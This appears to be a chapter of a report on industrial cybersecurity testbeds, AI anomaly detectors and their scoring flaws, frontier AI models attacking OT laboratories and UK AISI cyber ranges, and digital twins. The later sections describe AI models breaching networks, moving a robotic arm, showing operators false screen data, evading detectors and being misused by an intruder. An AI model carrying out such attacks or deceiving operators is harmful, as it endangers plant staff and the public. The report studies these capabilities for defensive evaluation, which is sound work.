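Goh and colleagues recorded the best-known SWaT dataset in December 2015. They emptied the tanks, then ran the plant day and night for 11 days, the first seven without attacks or faults and the last four with attacks. The plant's data historian logged 51 sensors and actuators once a second, including one pump that was not yet installed, and produced 946,722 samples. The tanks took five to six hours to fill, so the "normal" recording begins with a start-up that a plant in continuous use would rarely go through.

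Goh and colleagues launched 36 attacks, each lasting from a few minutes to an hour. Of these, 26 targeted a single point, such as one level sensor. Four targeted several points in one stage, two targeted one point in each of several stages, and four targeted several points in several stages. They worked from inside the network that links the PLCs to the supervisory computer and replaced genuine sensor values with false ones.

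One attack raised the reported level of a tank to 1,100 millimetres for seven minutes. The PLC responded as if the tank held too much water and kept pumping it to the next stage, while the real level fell below the low mark. A longer attack could have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps.

Another attack, meant to make a tank overflow, shows how hard it is to label such data. The testers stopped a pump and held the reported level at 700 millimetres for 12 minutes, but the readings took nearly two hours to settle. Because the testers labelled the data by the start and end times in their attack log, the disturbed readings after the 12 minutes count as normal. If a detector keeps its alarm on until the plant recovers, the alarms after that point count as false.

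The recording's stated assumptions limit its use. Goh and colleagues assumed that no significant attack takes less than a second, so the process data can't be used to test a detector on faster attacks. They also assumed that the PLCs' firmware never changes, which excludes attacks that alter it. And since the normal week contained no faults, the data is of little help in testing whether a detector confuses a broken pump with an attack.

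The SWaT dataset paper lists 36 attacks, while iTrust's web page lists 41 for the same four days. Anyone reporting the share of these attacks that a detector caught should say which list they used. iTrust has corrected the normal data by removing 30 minutes in which staff were draining a tank. Later recordings include malware attacks from 2019 that stole stored data or disrupted the process, and about 100 hours of attack-free operation in December 2023, when SWaT was connected to a neighbouring water-distribution testbed.

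### Two testbeds made of software

Pramadi and colleagues' testbed, SIMPLE-ICS, reproduces a whole industrial company on two servers. It has 51 virtual machines (computers imitated in software) in six network segments: an outside world with an imitation internet and the attackers' machines, a buffer zone for services such as email, an office network, a buffer zone between office and factory, a control network, and a network of internet-connected factory devices.

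The factory comes from Factory I/O, a commercial simulation program. One simulated process makes metal lids, and the other sorts boxes by weight. Pramadi and colleagues call these digital twins, but they are twins only in the looser sense, because they are stock scenes and not models of any particular factory. Free programs act as the PLCs and operator screens.

Programs simulate five kinds of employee to generate the ordinary activity. A typical office worker browses the web five times a day, edits three documents and handles ten emails, while an engineer logs in twice a day for maintenance. Two of the roles are victims, who open malicious attachments or run infected programs. This is much better than an empty network, but the simulated employees repeat scripted routines, and real employees may be harder for a detector to predict.

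The staged attack follows the pattern of real attacks on Ukraine's power grid. It starts with a deceptive email in the office, continues with stolen passwords, crosses into the control network, and ends with changes to the process settings. An attack-emulation program carries out every phase except the email, which the testers handle themselves. The full sequence matters because a detector given data on only the final change to a pump cannot use the earlier warning signs. Pramadi and colleagues compared nine other testbeds and found none that fully reproduced both the office systems and the control network.

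SIMPLE-ICS uses software devices in place of real industrial hardware, and its builders acknowledge that these may miss some of the timing and physical limits of the originals. They measured an average delay of 1.29 milliseconds within the control network. They consider this acceptable, but write that safety-critical operations typically need a response in less than a millisecond. The testbed is therefore much better suited to tracing an intruder's route through a company than to testing whether a safety controller reacts in time.

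Brown and colleagues worried instead that a detector developed on one plant may only work on that plant, so their testbed, ICS-SimLab, makes it easy to switch between plants. A user describes a plant in a single configuration file, which lists its devices, connections and starting values and points to short programs for the control logic and the physical process. The software then creates a container for each device. Containers are isolated software environments that share one operating system, so they need much less computing power than virtual machines, and the whole plant can run on one computer.

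The testbed comes with three ready-made simulated plants: a solar-power system that switches to mains electricity when the sun is weak, a bottle-filling line, and a transformer with a circuit breaker. The simulated process and the devices exchange information through a shared database. When a valve opens, the valve's program writes the change to the database, the process program calculates the new tank level, and the sensor's program reads it.

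Brown and colleagues ran nine types of attack on all three plants and published labelled recordings of the traffic. The attacks gathered information about the devices, inserted false values, issued unauthorised commands or flooded the network with messages. A developer can train a detector on the bottle-filling line and test it on the transformer, which is a better test of generality than using more data from the line.

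ICS-SimLab simulates each PLC as a Python program, so it can't reproduce attacks on a particular device or its firmware. Its builders also suggest that specialised software could model the physical processes more accurately. The published data includes each message's source network address. Unless developers remove that column, a detector could learn to recognise the attacker's computer instead of the attack.

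### Adding real hardware

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect a real device to a simulated process, such as a real PLC to a simulated water tank. The simulator calculates the water level, and an interface turns it into the electrical signal a level sensor would produce. The PLC runs its usual program and sends a command to the pump. The interface passes that command back to the simulator, which uses it to calculate the next level.

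All of this has to happen at the speed of the real process. If the PLC reads its inputs every 100 milliseconds but the simulator needs 150 to calculate each step, the PLC will sometimes act on an outdated level. Testers could then blame the device for a delay that the simulator caused.

A properly done hardware-in-the-loop test shows how quickly the actual device responds, how it handles corrupted messages and whether it recovers after a crash. Testers can let a simulated tank overflow as often as they like, but what they learn about the water depends on the accuracy of the model. The term is also used more loosely. For example, the "hardware-in-the-loop modules" in ICS-SimLab are Python programs and involve no hardware.

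HAI, a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, exists mainly to produce data for AI detectors. Its operators have added sensors and attacks over successive releases, and the HAICon competition has set reference scores. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh call HAI one of the most widely adopted benchmarks in the field.

A hybrid testbed combines real and virtual parts, and it can be small. In *SCASS*, d'Ambrosio, Capodagli and colleagues (2025) fitted one into a metal cabinet, where four real PLCs share a network with containers on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The parts they list cost about $2,470, including $1,605 for the network switch. They used the testbed to imitate EPIC, a small electrical grid that iTrust runs, and staged attacks in which false commands open a circuit breaker and disconnect a generator.

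SCASS has no generator and does not simulate any physical process, so it can show that a false command gets through but not what would happen to the grid afterwards. It also uses only Modbus, while EPIC uses protocols designed for electrical substations. SCASS is more realistic than ICS-SimLab in one respect, because it uses real PLCs, but ICS-SimLab does calculate what happens when a valve opens.

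The table compares the three types in general terms.

| | Physical | Virtual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, including staff and maintenance | Low; one or two computers may be enough | Depends on the devices and the simulator |
| Safety | Real water, chemicals and electricity limit what testers can try | No equipment to damage | Testers can damage the devices but not the simulated process |
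| Timing | Real, but at laboratory scale | Depends on the host computer and its workload | Real for the devices, if the simulator keeps up |
| Repeatability | Wear and starting conditions vary, and resets are slow | Testers can reload the same starting state | Testers can reload the software but must reset the devices |
| Ease of sharing | Others need recordings, a visit or remote access | Others can copy the files | Others can copy the software but must buy the devices |

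Of the 24 testbeds that Alqahtani and Hammoudeh compare, nine are publicly available or open source. Those nine include three of the four that run in containers or the cloud, but only one of the four classed as physical.

Their fidelity grades are less useful. Their criteria reserve "High" for testbeds with real industrial hardware, yet they also give it to two testbeds they class as virtual. Even a consistent grade wouldn't show which parts of each testbed are realistic. SWaT uses real water, for example, while SIMPLE-ICS includes an office where someone can open a malicious email.

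### Connecting an AI system

A detector only reads data, so it is the easiest kind of AI system to connect to a testbed. Researchers can run it on a recording, which lets them compare detectors on identical data. They can also connect it to a live testbed to see whether it keeps up with incoming readings, handles gaps in the data and still works when attackers change their methods.

iTrust offers an example of the live approach. Its Distributed Attack Detection system reads SWaT's sensors and checks them for signs of attack. iTrust says that the developers improved it step by step through extensive experiments on SWaT. That is a sensible way to build a detector, but a later success on SWaT is then weak evidence about other plants, since the developers have already adapted the detector to this one.

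A controller has to be tested on a process that responds, because its actions affect the next readings. A recording in which a valve stayed shut can't show what would have happened if the controller had opened it. On SWaT, researchers can load their own code into the PLCs, so they could let an AI controller manage the level of one tank while the ordinary programs run everything else. A cautious team would first have it calculate commands without sending them, and would block its access to the interlocks throughout.

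An agent needs tools and an account. To test the water plant's assistant, the testers would give it copies of the manuals and the maintenance log, a tool for searching the historian, and a login with the same permissions it will have at the plant. If the assistant can read everything at the plant but only a few harmless files in the test, the testers won't discover what it does with a misleading log entry. They should also save every search it makes, every result it receives and the state of the plant at the time. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a bad recommendation came from the model or from an outdated reading.

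Testbeds designed for agents are beginning to appear. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh list one that imitates the control networks of a power grid and a chemical plant, for evaluating "cyber agents".

### Who runs testbeds and who can use them

Universities built all four testbeds described in detail above, some with military support. Singapore's defence ministry funded SWaT, and the Italian military's cyber command supplied the hardware for SCASS. Keeping physical testbeds running takes continuing public money. iTrust's newsletter (2019) reports S$17.2 million in additional funding for research and testbed operations, which brought the centre's total research funding to nearly S$43 million.

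iTrust rents out its testbeds to universities, companies and government agencies, which can work on site or connect remotely. It also shares recordings with researchers around the world. For people who want to practise attack and defence without touching the real plant, iTrust (2022) prepared a software copy of all six SWaT stages for an international exercise. The builders of SIMPLE-ICS, ICS-SimLab and SCASS have published their code or configuration files, so outsiders can set up their own copies.

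The European Union supports a larger scheme for companies that develop AI, called the Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs). They combine physical and virtual test sites and are open to all technology providers in Europe, according to the European Commission's *Testing and experimentation facilities*. Four started in January 2023, for health care, agriculture and food, manufacturing, and cities. The EU, its member states and 128 partners committed €220 million, according to The Next Web's *EU launches four new testing facilities to develop responsible AI* (2023). Each facility is a network of sites, and together they have locations in 16 member states.

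The manufacturing facility, AI-MATTERS, most closely resembles the testbeds in this section. It has seven main nodes and runs until the end of 2027, according to AIMEN's *Artificial intelligence manufacturing testing and experimentation network for European industries*. It assesses performance, robustness, compatibility with existing machines and compliance with safety rules. Small companies can get a discount, and the Czech partner, CIIRC CTU, has offered up to 100 per cent off projects finished by the end of June 2026.

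Buyers should check which kind of service produced a report from such a facility. The Danish Technological Institute's *AI-MATTERS* describes three. A study estimates the economic potential of using AI in a particular factory, without any physical testing. A test examines a product in a generic manufacturing setting and leads to a certificate or a report on its suitability. An experiment starts from one customer's requirements and compares solutions. If the vendor of the water plant's detector presented a certificate from the generic test, the owner would still need to ask what equipment the testers used and whether they staged any attacks.

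## What testbeds have shown about AI systems, and where the results stop

Researchers use industrial testbeds to study AI as both defender and attacker. They have scored many learned detectors on recordings from SWaT, the small treatment plant in Singapore, and from similar set-ups. In 2026, testers had general-purpose AI models attack laboratory networks and measured how far they got. Detector scores tend to make a plant look better protected than it is. An AI attacker's success shows only that an attack worked on one network, often under conditions that favoured the attacker.

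### How well detectors score

Most of these detectors learn only from normal operation. *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Deng and Hooi, 2021) describes a well-known design that learns which sensors tend to move together and predicts each sensor's next reading from recent readings of the related sensors. If a tank's level normally rises only when water flows in, a rise without inflow produces a large prediction error. The detector flags any moment when the error passes a threshold.

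Researchers compare the flags with the log of staged attacks and usually report three numbers:

precision = flagged attack readings / all flagged readings

recall = flagged attack readings / all attack readings

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either precision or recall is low. On SWaT, Deng and Hooi's detector had a precision of 99 per cent and a recall of 68 per cent, for an F1 of 0.81. Almost every reading it flagged came from an attack, but it missed about a third of the attack readings.

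The same F1 score could mean that the detector noticed every attack a third of the way through, which would be useful to the owner of the imaginary water plant, or that it missed a third of the attacks entirely.

Other datasets raise similar problems. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh list several from the water industry, including BATADAL, a simulated water-distribution dataset made for a contest between detectors. They say the field's persistent problems include a lack of modern attack scenarios and the difficulty of validating AI-based defences. They also note that researchers still use general network datasets as baselines. One of these, KDD Cup 1999, comes from a simulated 1998 military network, so a good score on it is very weak evidence that a detector would work on a system of pumps and valves.

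### How point adjustment inflates the score

The 0.81 above is based on scoring each reading separately. Many published scores use a more generous rule called point adjustment, which counts every reading in an attack as flagged if the detector flags at least one. This is reasonable in that operators need only one alarm to start investigating, so one early in a long attack is enough. But a long attack also gives a useless detector many chances to flag a reading by luck.

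Take a program that ignores the sensors and flags 1 per cent of readings at random. The chance that it flags none of the n readings in an attack is 0.99ⁿ, so its chance of "finding" the attack is:

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

An attack of 1,000 readings lasts about 17 minutes at one reading a second. The probability that the program misses every reading is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so it finds the attack with a probability of 99.996 per cent. For a five-minute attack, the probability is still 95 per cent.

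The effect on the F1 score is just as large. In the four days of SWaT data that contain attacks, about 12 per cent of the readings were taken during an attack. Suppose a recording has 100,000 readings, 12,000 of them taken during attacks, and the random program flags at least one reading in each attack.

| | Without point adjustment | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack readings counted as flagged | 120 of 12,000 | 12,000 of 12,000 |
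| Normal readings flagged | 880 of 88,000 | 880 of 88,000 |
| Precision | 12% | 93% |
| Recall | 1% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The rule raises precision as well as recall because one flag that happens to fall during an attack can count as a thousand correctly flagged readings, while a false flag counts as only one error.

Kim, Choi and colleagues demonstrated the problem on real datasets in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022). With point adjustment, random scores did better on SWaT than the published detectors in their comparison. They proposed crediting a detector with a whole attack only if it flags more than a chosen percentage of the attack's readings. At 20 percent, the random program would almost never get credit for a long attack.

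Their rule still doesn't measure delay. In the SWaT attack that made a tank look too full for seven minutes, the real level was falling the whole time. An alarm in the seventh minute would leave operators much less time than one in the first, but point adjustment scores both the same. The owner would learn more from the share of attacks the detector found, the delay before each alarm, and the number of false alarms a day.

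Developers can also inflate scores without meaning to. If they choose the alarm threshold after looking at the labelled attacks, they are using information that nobody at a working plant will have. Because the SWaT attacks are public, a team can also try 20 versions of a detector on them and publish the best one, which may have scored highest only because it suits those attacks.

### False alarms at a working plant

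A detector that checks one reading a second makes 86,400 checks a day. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would flag 864 normal readings a day, or one every 100 seconds, and operators would soon stop looking at its alarms.

A common remedy is to wait for several flags in a row. If false flags were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, and the operators would get about one false alarm every 12 days. In a real plant, however, false flags are rarely independent. A valve that starts to stick produces odd readings for hours, and during that time three flags in a row are as likely as one. Waiting for more flags also delays the alarm in a real attack.

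Precision on a test recording is a poor guide to how many false alarms operators would face, because it depends on how common attacks are in the recording. Deng and Hooi reduced the SWaT data to one reading every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. Their precision and recall imply that the detector flagged about 0.06 per cent of the normal readings. At that rate, a plant would get about five false flags a day. Operators could tolerate that, especially if some of the flags occurred close together and counted as one alarm.

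Suppose the plant suffers one 30-minute attack a year. The attack contains 180 readings, and a detector with 68 per cent recall flags about 120 of them. Over the same year it also flags about 1,900 normal readings, so its precision is about 6 per cent, compared with 99 per cent on the recording. The detector is as good as before, but its precision was higher on the recording because the testers packed dozens of attacks into four days.

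This calculation also assumes that the plant's normal readings stay as predictable as SWaT's were, which is optimistic. The SWaT recording covers 11 days in December, so it includes no summer peak in demand and no replacement of a worn-out pump. A detector trained on data from one season may flag normal readings from the next as an attack.

The owner can raise the threshold, which hides small attacks along with the seasonal changes, or retrain the detector on recent data. Retraining is usually better, but if an intruder is already inside the plant, the detector may learn the attack as normal.

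Researchers could test for this kind of drift with iTrust's data by training a detector on the normal week from 2015 and running it on the attack-free recording from 2023. Every alarm would be false, though SWaT's newer connection to a neighbouring testbed might cause some of them.

### A second plant and an attacker who adapts

Deng and Hooi also tested their design on WADI, a larger water-distribution testbed. Researchers use WADI to study how the effects of an attack spread, according to Alqahtani and Hammoudeh. The design's precision on WADI was 97.5 per cent, almost as high as on SWaT, but recall fell from 68 to 40 per cent and F1 from 0.81 to 0.57.

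The drop came even though they had trained the WADI detector on WADI's own normal data. They had to, because a program that predicts SWaT's readings can't run on a plant with different sensors. A developer can therefore reuse a design and a training procedure at another plant, but has to train a new detector each time. The water plant's owner would be buying a detector that nobody had tested against an attack, because the plant's records contain none.

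Two plants are too few to tell how much a score usually changes, but they do show that the score of 0.81 depends on more than the design. Detectors that look at network traffic may transfer better between plants, because different plants often use the same protocols. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh describe a physical testbed called CrossTest that combines energy and manufacturing systems so that researchers can check whether a detector works in both.

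Another weakness of a fixed set of attacks is that nobody designed them to evade the detector under test. Erba, Taormina and colleagues designed attacks for this purpose in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2020). They studied detectors that compare sensor readings with a learned model of the process, and asked how well an attacker could hide by falsifying some of the readings.

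The detectors performed well against the simplest attack, which is to replay old, normal readings. An attacker who controlled fewer than 95 per cent of the readings usually caused more alarms by replaying old values, because they no longer agreed with the genuine ones. This is good evidence that learning the relationships between sensors makes a detector harder to evade.

The detector was much less effective against attackers who took the relationships between sensor readings into account. On WADI data, altering the readings of four of the 82 sensors reduced its recall from 0.68 to 0.12. Erba and colleagues tested one attacker who could consult the detector and another who knew only what normal data looked like. The second attacker's method worked against three types of neural network, so keeping the detector's design secret would not have protected it much. The researchers also ran the attacks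 in real time on an industrial testbed.

The same detector therefore caught most of the attack readings or very few, depending on what the attacker knew and which sensors the attacker could reach. A recall figure is incomplete without that information. The owner can find out which sensors an intruder could falsify together and ask the vendor to test that combination.

Singh and colleagues reach a similar judgement about SWaT using their weakest-link rule, which gives a claim the grade of the weakest evidence it depends on. They grade SWaT Strong on six dimensions but Weak on attack coverage and transfer to other plants. The claim that a detector would protect a real plant is therefore Weak. This seems right, and it isn't a criticism of the testbed, because only evidence from different attacks and plants could raise the grade.

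### AI models in an industrial laboratory

People planned the attacks in the SWaT recording beforehand. In 2026 Booz Allen, a US consulting and technology company, tested AI models that did the planning themselves. It gave frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, eight attack objectives in an isolated industrial laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, reports that the models achieved all eight. In the last test, a model found a robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

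The laboratory represented a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and sensors, arranged in the layered zones of a working factory. A model that sends a command to a real controller has to handle the controller's actual response, which may be to reject the command.

The testers told the models where the network's subnets began and ended but gave them no program code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. One model detected a device repeatedly sending the same unanswered network request and correctly identified the device as safety-critical. Another found that one piece of supervisory software had live connections to 14 industrial devices, so controlling that software would give access to all of them. It also determined that it could send real commands to the controllers while showing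 false information on the operators' screens.

If the water plant's detector takes its readings from the same supervisory software as the operators' screens, an intruder who controls that software may be able to deceive both. A test on recorded data can't reveal this, because using the recording means assuming a particular route from the sensors to the detector.

In the most widely repeated result, which comes from a single run, a model went from breaching the network perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, also counts the time from the perimeter breach, so the figure excludes the time needed to get in. It is still short enough to be a problem for a plant where the person who handles security alerts is asleep or covers several sites.

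The models faced defences including firewalls, network segmentation (dividing a network into separate zones) and security software on individual computers. These slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity, but the models often changed their methods or found another route. Pogorelec reports two obstacles on the equipment itself. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Two incidents can't establish how often such settings work, but they suggest that a plant's owner should find out which devices have them.

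The test provides little basis for estimating whether a good security team would have acted on a flag and stopped the models. Pogorelec concludes that 16 minutes leaves a defender working at human speed almost no time to intervene. That inference is reasonable given the timing, but testing it would require including defenders and counting how often they succeeded.

"All eight objectives" means that the models reached each goal at least once, not that 100 per cent of their attacks succeeded. Calculating a success rate would require the number of attempts at each goal, under a fixed limit on time and cost. Booz Allen also chose the goals, so they are not a random sample of what attackers might want.

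Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the results. It sells security monitoring, which its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* presents on the same page as the Chantilly laboratory. ExecutiveBiz reports that the company has also introduced Guile, a product that plants misleading signals on a network to lead AI attackers away from important systems. This interest is a reason to want another organisation to repeat the tests, though it doesn't cast doubt on whether the robotic arm moved.

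How far the results carry over depends heavily on the plant. The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but the models reduced the time and expertise required. A plant that has replaced every default password would be harder to attack than the laboratory, though how much harder is unknown. Attacks could be easier than in the laboratory if anyone can reach the plant's controllers from the internet, as was the case at the plants the Iran-linked group attacked.

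*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a report that Anthropic's model Claude could help hackers plan attacks on PLCs that water utilities use. A case outside the laboratory is better evidence of whether test results carry over to real systems. In May, the industrial security company Dragos reported that an intruder had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI picked out a management interface in the water sector as a possible way into industrial equipment.

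According to Pogorelec, the AI reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target and plan an approach, but it did not invent a new attack, and there was no evidence that the intruder reached any control system. This one case matches the early part of what happened in Chantilly, but it is no evidence that the later part, in which the models took over equipment, would work at a real plant.

### The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

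The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses cyber ranges to check whether a model can carry out a whole attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. The early version finished it in three of ten attempts and a later version in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

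Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If the attempts were independent, three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six out of ten with about 26 to 88 per cent. These ranges overlap so much that the improvement between versions could have been partly luck. The model could certainly finish Cooling Tower, since one success is enough to show that.

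These earlier ranges were easier to attack than a well-defended network. AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find, and the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools. Models also lost no points for actions that would have set off alerts, no matter how many. Like point adjustment, this scoring rule is generous, but here it benefits the attacker.

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range, Zero Energy. Despite its name, it imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, not a power station. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK's hardest AI hacking test* (2026).

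Zero Energy has separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated computer for privileged administration. It has no deliberately planted attack route. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and gave them no other guidance, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

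The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded every time a run finished, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines used that figure, but the median better represents the model's typical run.

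Twelve successes in 12 independent runs put a lower bound of about 78 per cent on the model's success rate, at 95 per cent confidence, but only for this range.

How the models succeeded is more informative than the bound. They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. On a range with a planted route, a model could succeed by recognising a familiar weakness. Success on Zero Energy is much better evidence that the models can attack a network whose weaknesses nobody planted.

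AISI lists many conditions that limit the result, some of which made the attack easier. Automated security software was running, but there was no security team, and no human or AI responded to incidents. AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections because they worked poorly on the virtual machines, and the software updates dated from before September 2026.

The models also started with more access than AISI intended. They had a computer on the network but no login details, and were supposed to break into some outer systems before reaching protected internal services. A router misconfiguration let them reach those services directly. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold. The next version of the range will test starts from outside and inside separately.

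Other conditions could have made the models' task easier or harder. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. The models therefore had less to search through, but also fewer weak points to exploit, such as an employee who might open a malicious email or an old server with a flaw that nobody has fixed in years.

The table puts the main conditions of the three tests side by side.

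| | Booz Allen's laboratory | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences | Firewalls, segmentation, security software on computers | No active defenders or defensive tools | Automated security software, no team responding |
| Starting access | Subnet boundaries; the 16 minutes began at the perimeter breach | Initial access to the network | A computer on the network without login details; the router mistake opened internal services |
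| Difference from a working plant | No real production; people approved physical actions | Small company network with a planted route | Small office network; no cloud services or real users |

AISI describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is sound as a statement about the models' abilities, since more time, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the result, and might have let GPT-5.6 Sol succeed too. But the result doesn't set a floor on the success rate against real companies, because the same models might succeed less often than in the test if a security team were watching and the router were correctly configured.

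AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and says the results do not reflect public use. Testing without safeguards is the right way to find out what a model can do, but how many people could obtain that capability depends on how well the safeguards work and who has access to a version without them.

The most important unknown for a defended plant may be whether AI attackers can avoid detection. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, measured evasion separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 per cent. The newer model was hardly any better at staying hidden on this measure, although it was much better at breaking in, always succeeding in AISI's tests on Zero Energy where GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

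Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the result on Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened. The two organisations may have used different standards, and Zero Energy lacked some protections and had a misconfigured router. The term "hardened" is too vague for the plant's owner to rely on until someone runs the same model on both sets of targets under the same rules.

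If Irregular's finding holds for industrial networks, detection is more valuable than the success rates alone suggest. A median attack of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy leaves time to respond if an alarm goes off early and somebody investigates it, though the 16-minute run in Chantilly leaves very little. An informative next test would let an AI model attack a physical water testbed while a learned detector monitors it and operators respond. The attacks would then not be limited to a fixed set, and the attacker would have to avoid setting off alarms.

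## Digital twins: what they are, how they are built and what they reveal

Attacks on SWaT show how well a detector protects SWaT, but the owner of the imaginary water plant has different tanks, pumps and pipes, and can't let an AI attack them. The owner could instead let the AI attack a digital twin that is kept in sync with the plant.

NASA did something similar in 1970, after an oxygen tank exploded aboard Apollo 13. Its engineers adjusted their simulators to match the damaged spacecraft and used them to find ways out of the emergency. *Digital Twins in Security Operations* (Empl, Koch and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 201 publications, describes this as an early form of digital twin. The term emerged at NASA around 2010, according to the US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), and much of the early work was on aircraft maintenance. Research on using twins for security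 began only around 2018.

### Model, shadow and twin

Kritzinger and Karner (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted published "twins" into three groups by how data moves between the physical object and the software. The table applies their scheme to the water plant.

| | From plant to software | From software to plant | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital model | By hand | By hand | An engineer types last month's flows into a simulation |
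| Digital shadow | Automatic | By hand | Live readings update the simulation, and staff decide what to do with its results |
| Digital twin | Automatic | Automatic | Live readings update the simulation, which also adjusts the pumps |

They found plenty of literature on models and shadows but little on twins in this strict sense, although authors often used the word "twin" for all three.

Other definitions are looser. The National Academies also require data to flow both ways, but they allow a person to carry the results back to the plant, so many digital shadows would count as twins. NIST's *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (2025) defines a twin as an electronic representation of a real-world entity, physical or not, and requires no data link. The 3D test site that Fremont's team built for their self-driving car and the stock factory scenes in SIMPLE-ICS are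 digital models by Kritzinger and Karner's standard.

The strict definition prevents a misunderstanding. If a vendor reports that a detector passed its tests "on a digital twin", the plant's owner may assume that the software reflected the current state of a real plant, when it may have simulated only a generic plant design.

During testing, however, an automatic link back to the plant is a risk, because an experiment could change the real equipment. Attackers could also get in through the link. In *Adaptive Digital Twin*, Alcaraz, Guzman and Lopez (2026) built a twin in the strict sense, but they restrict the return link during tests to prevent experiments from changing the equipment. They write that the twin then acts more like a digital shadow. Testers therefore have little reason to insist on the strict definition, but they do need to ask which plant the data came from and how recent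 it is.

### Building a twin

To build a digital twin, engineers first inventory the plant's devices, their software and the connections between them. A pump left out of the inventory will also be missing from the twin. Empl and colleagues point out that a complete inventory is difficult to make because some devices are often offline and sensors may not show up on the ordinary network.

The next step is to model the physical process, using physics equations, a program trained on the plant's records, or both. For a simple tank, the water-level equation that testbed builders use is enough. Suppose a tank at the water plant has a floor area of 2 square metres. A pump delivers 0.010 cubic metres a second, and 0.008 flows out. The level then rises by (0.010 − 0.008) / 2 = 0.001 metres, or 1 millimetre, every second.

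An equation like this can predict what will happen in situations that have never occurred, if it still holds in them. A trained model can capture effects that nobody thought to write down, such as a valve that sticks in cold weather, but it is unreliable outside the conditions in its training data. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) considers combinations of equations and trained models productive, though gaps in theory and methods still limit their use.

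A twin for security testing also needs the plant's control programs and network. Alcaraz's team gave every device its own software container, with the same control logic and network address as the original. Where a software copy isn't good enough, engineers can connect a real PLC, as in a hardware-in-the-loop test.

Engineers then set up the data links, usually from the historian or directly from the devices. Each reading needs an accurate time stamp because readings can arrive out of order.

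Engineers can use the incoming data to calibrate the model, which means adjusting its unknown values until its output matches the plant's records. If the tank's level rises by 60 millimetres in a minute and the outflow is 0.008, the pump must be delivering 0.010. The level alone doesn't determine the inflow, since an inflow of 0.011 and an outflow of 0.009 would produce the same rise. The engineers therefore need a flow meter on at least one of the pipes.

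Calibration sets values that change slowly, such as a pump's output. Synchronisation matches the twin's current state to the plant's, so that both have the same pumps running and the same amount of water in each tank. The twin might take the measured level as a new starting point once a minute and calculate onwards from there. If the twin runs ten seconds behind the plant, its level for this tank will be 10 millimetres too low even if the model is perfect.

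Engineers measure the remaining gap by comparing the twin's predictions with readings they didn't use for calibration. Suppose the pump wears and now delivers only 0.009 cubic metres a second. The real level rises by 0.5 millimetres a second, while the twin's still rises by 1 millimetre a second. After 60 seconds the two levels differ by 30 millimetres.

Recalibrating the twin removes this gap, but the plant keeps changing. The National Academies conclude that engineers have to keep checking a twin for as long as they use it, because new sensors and changes in the data or the plant can invalidate earlier checks. A major alteration to the plant may require rebuilding much of the model. The Academies also found little published work on maintaining twins after they are built.

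### Replaying, asking "what if" and running alongside

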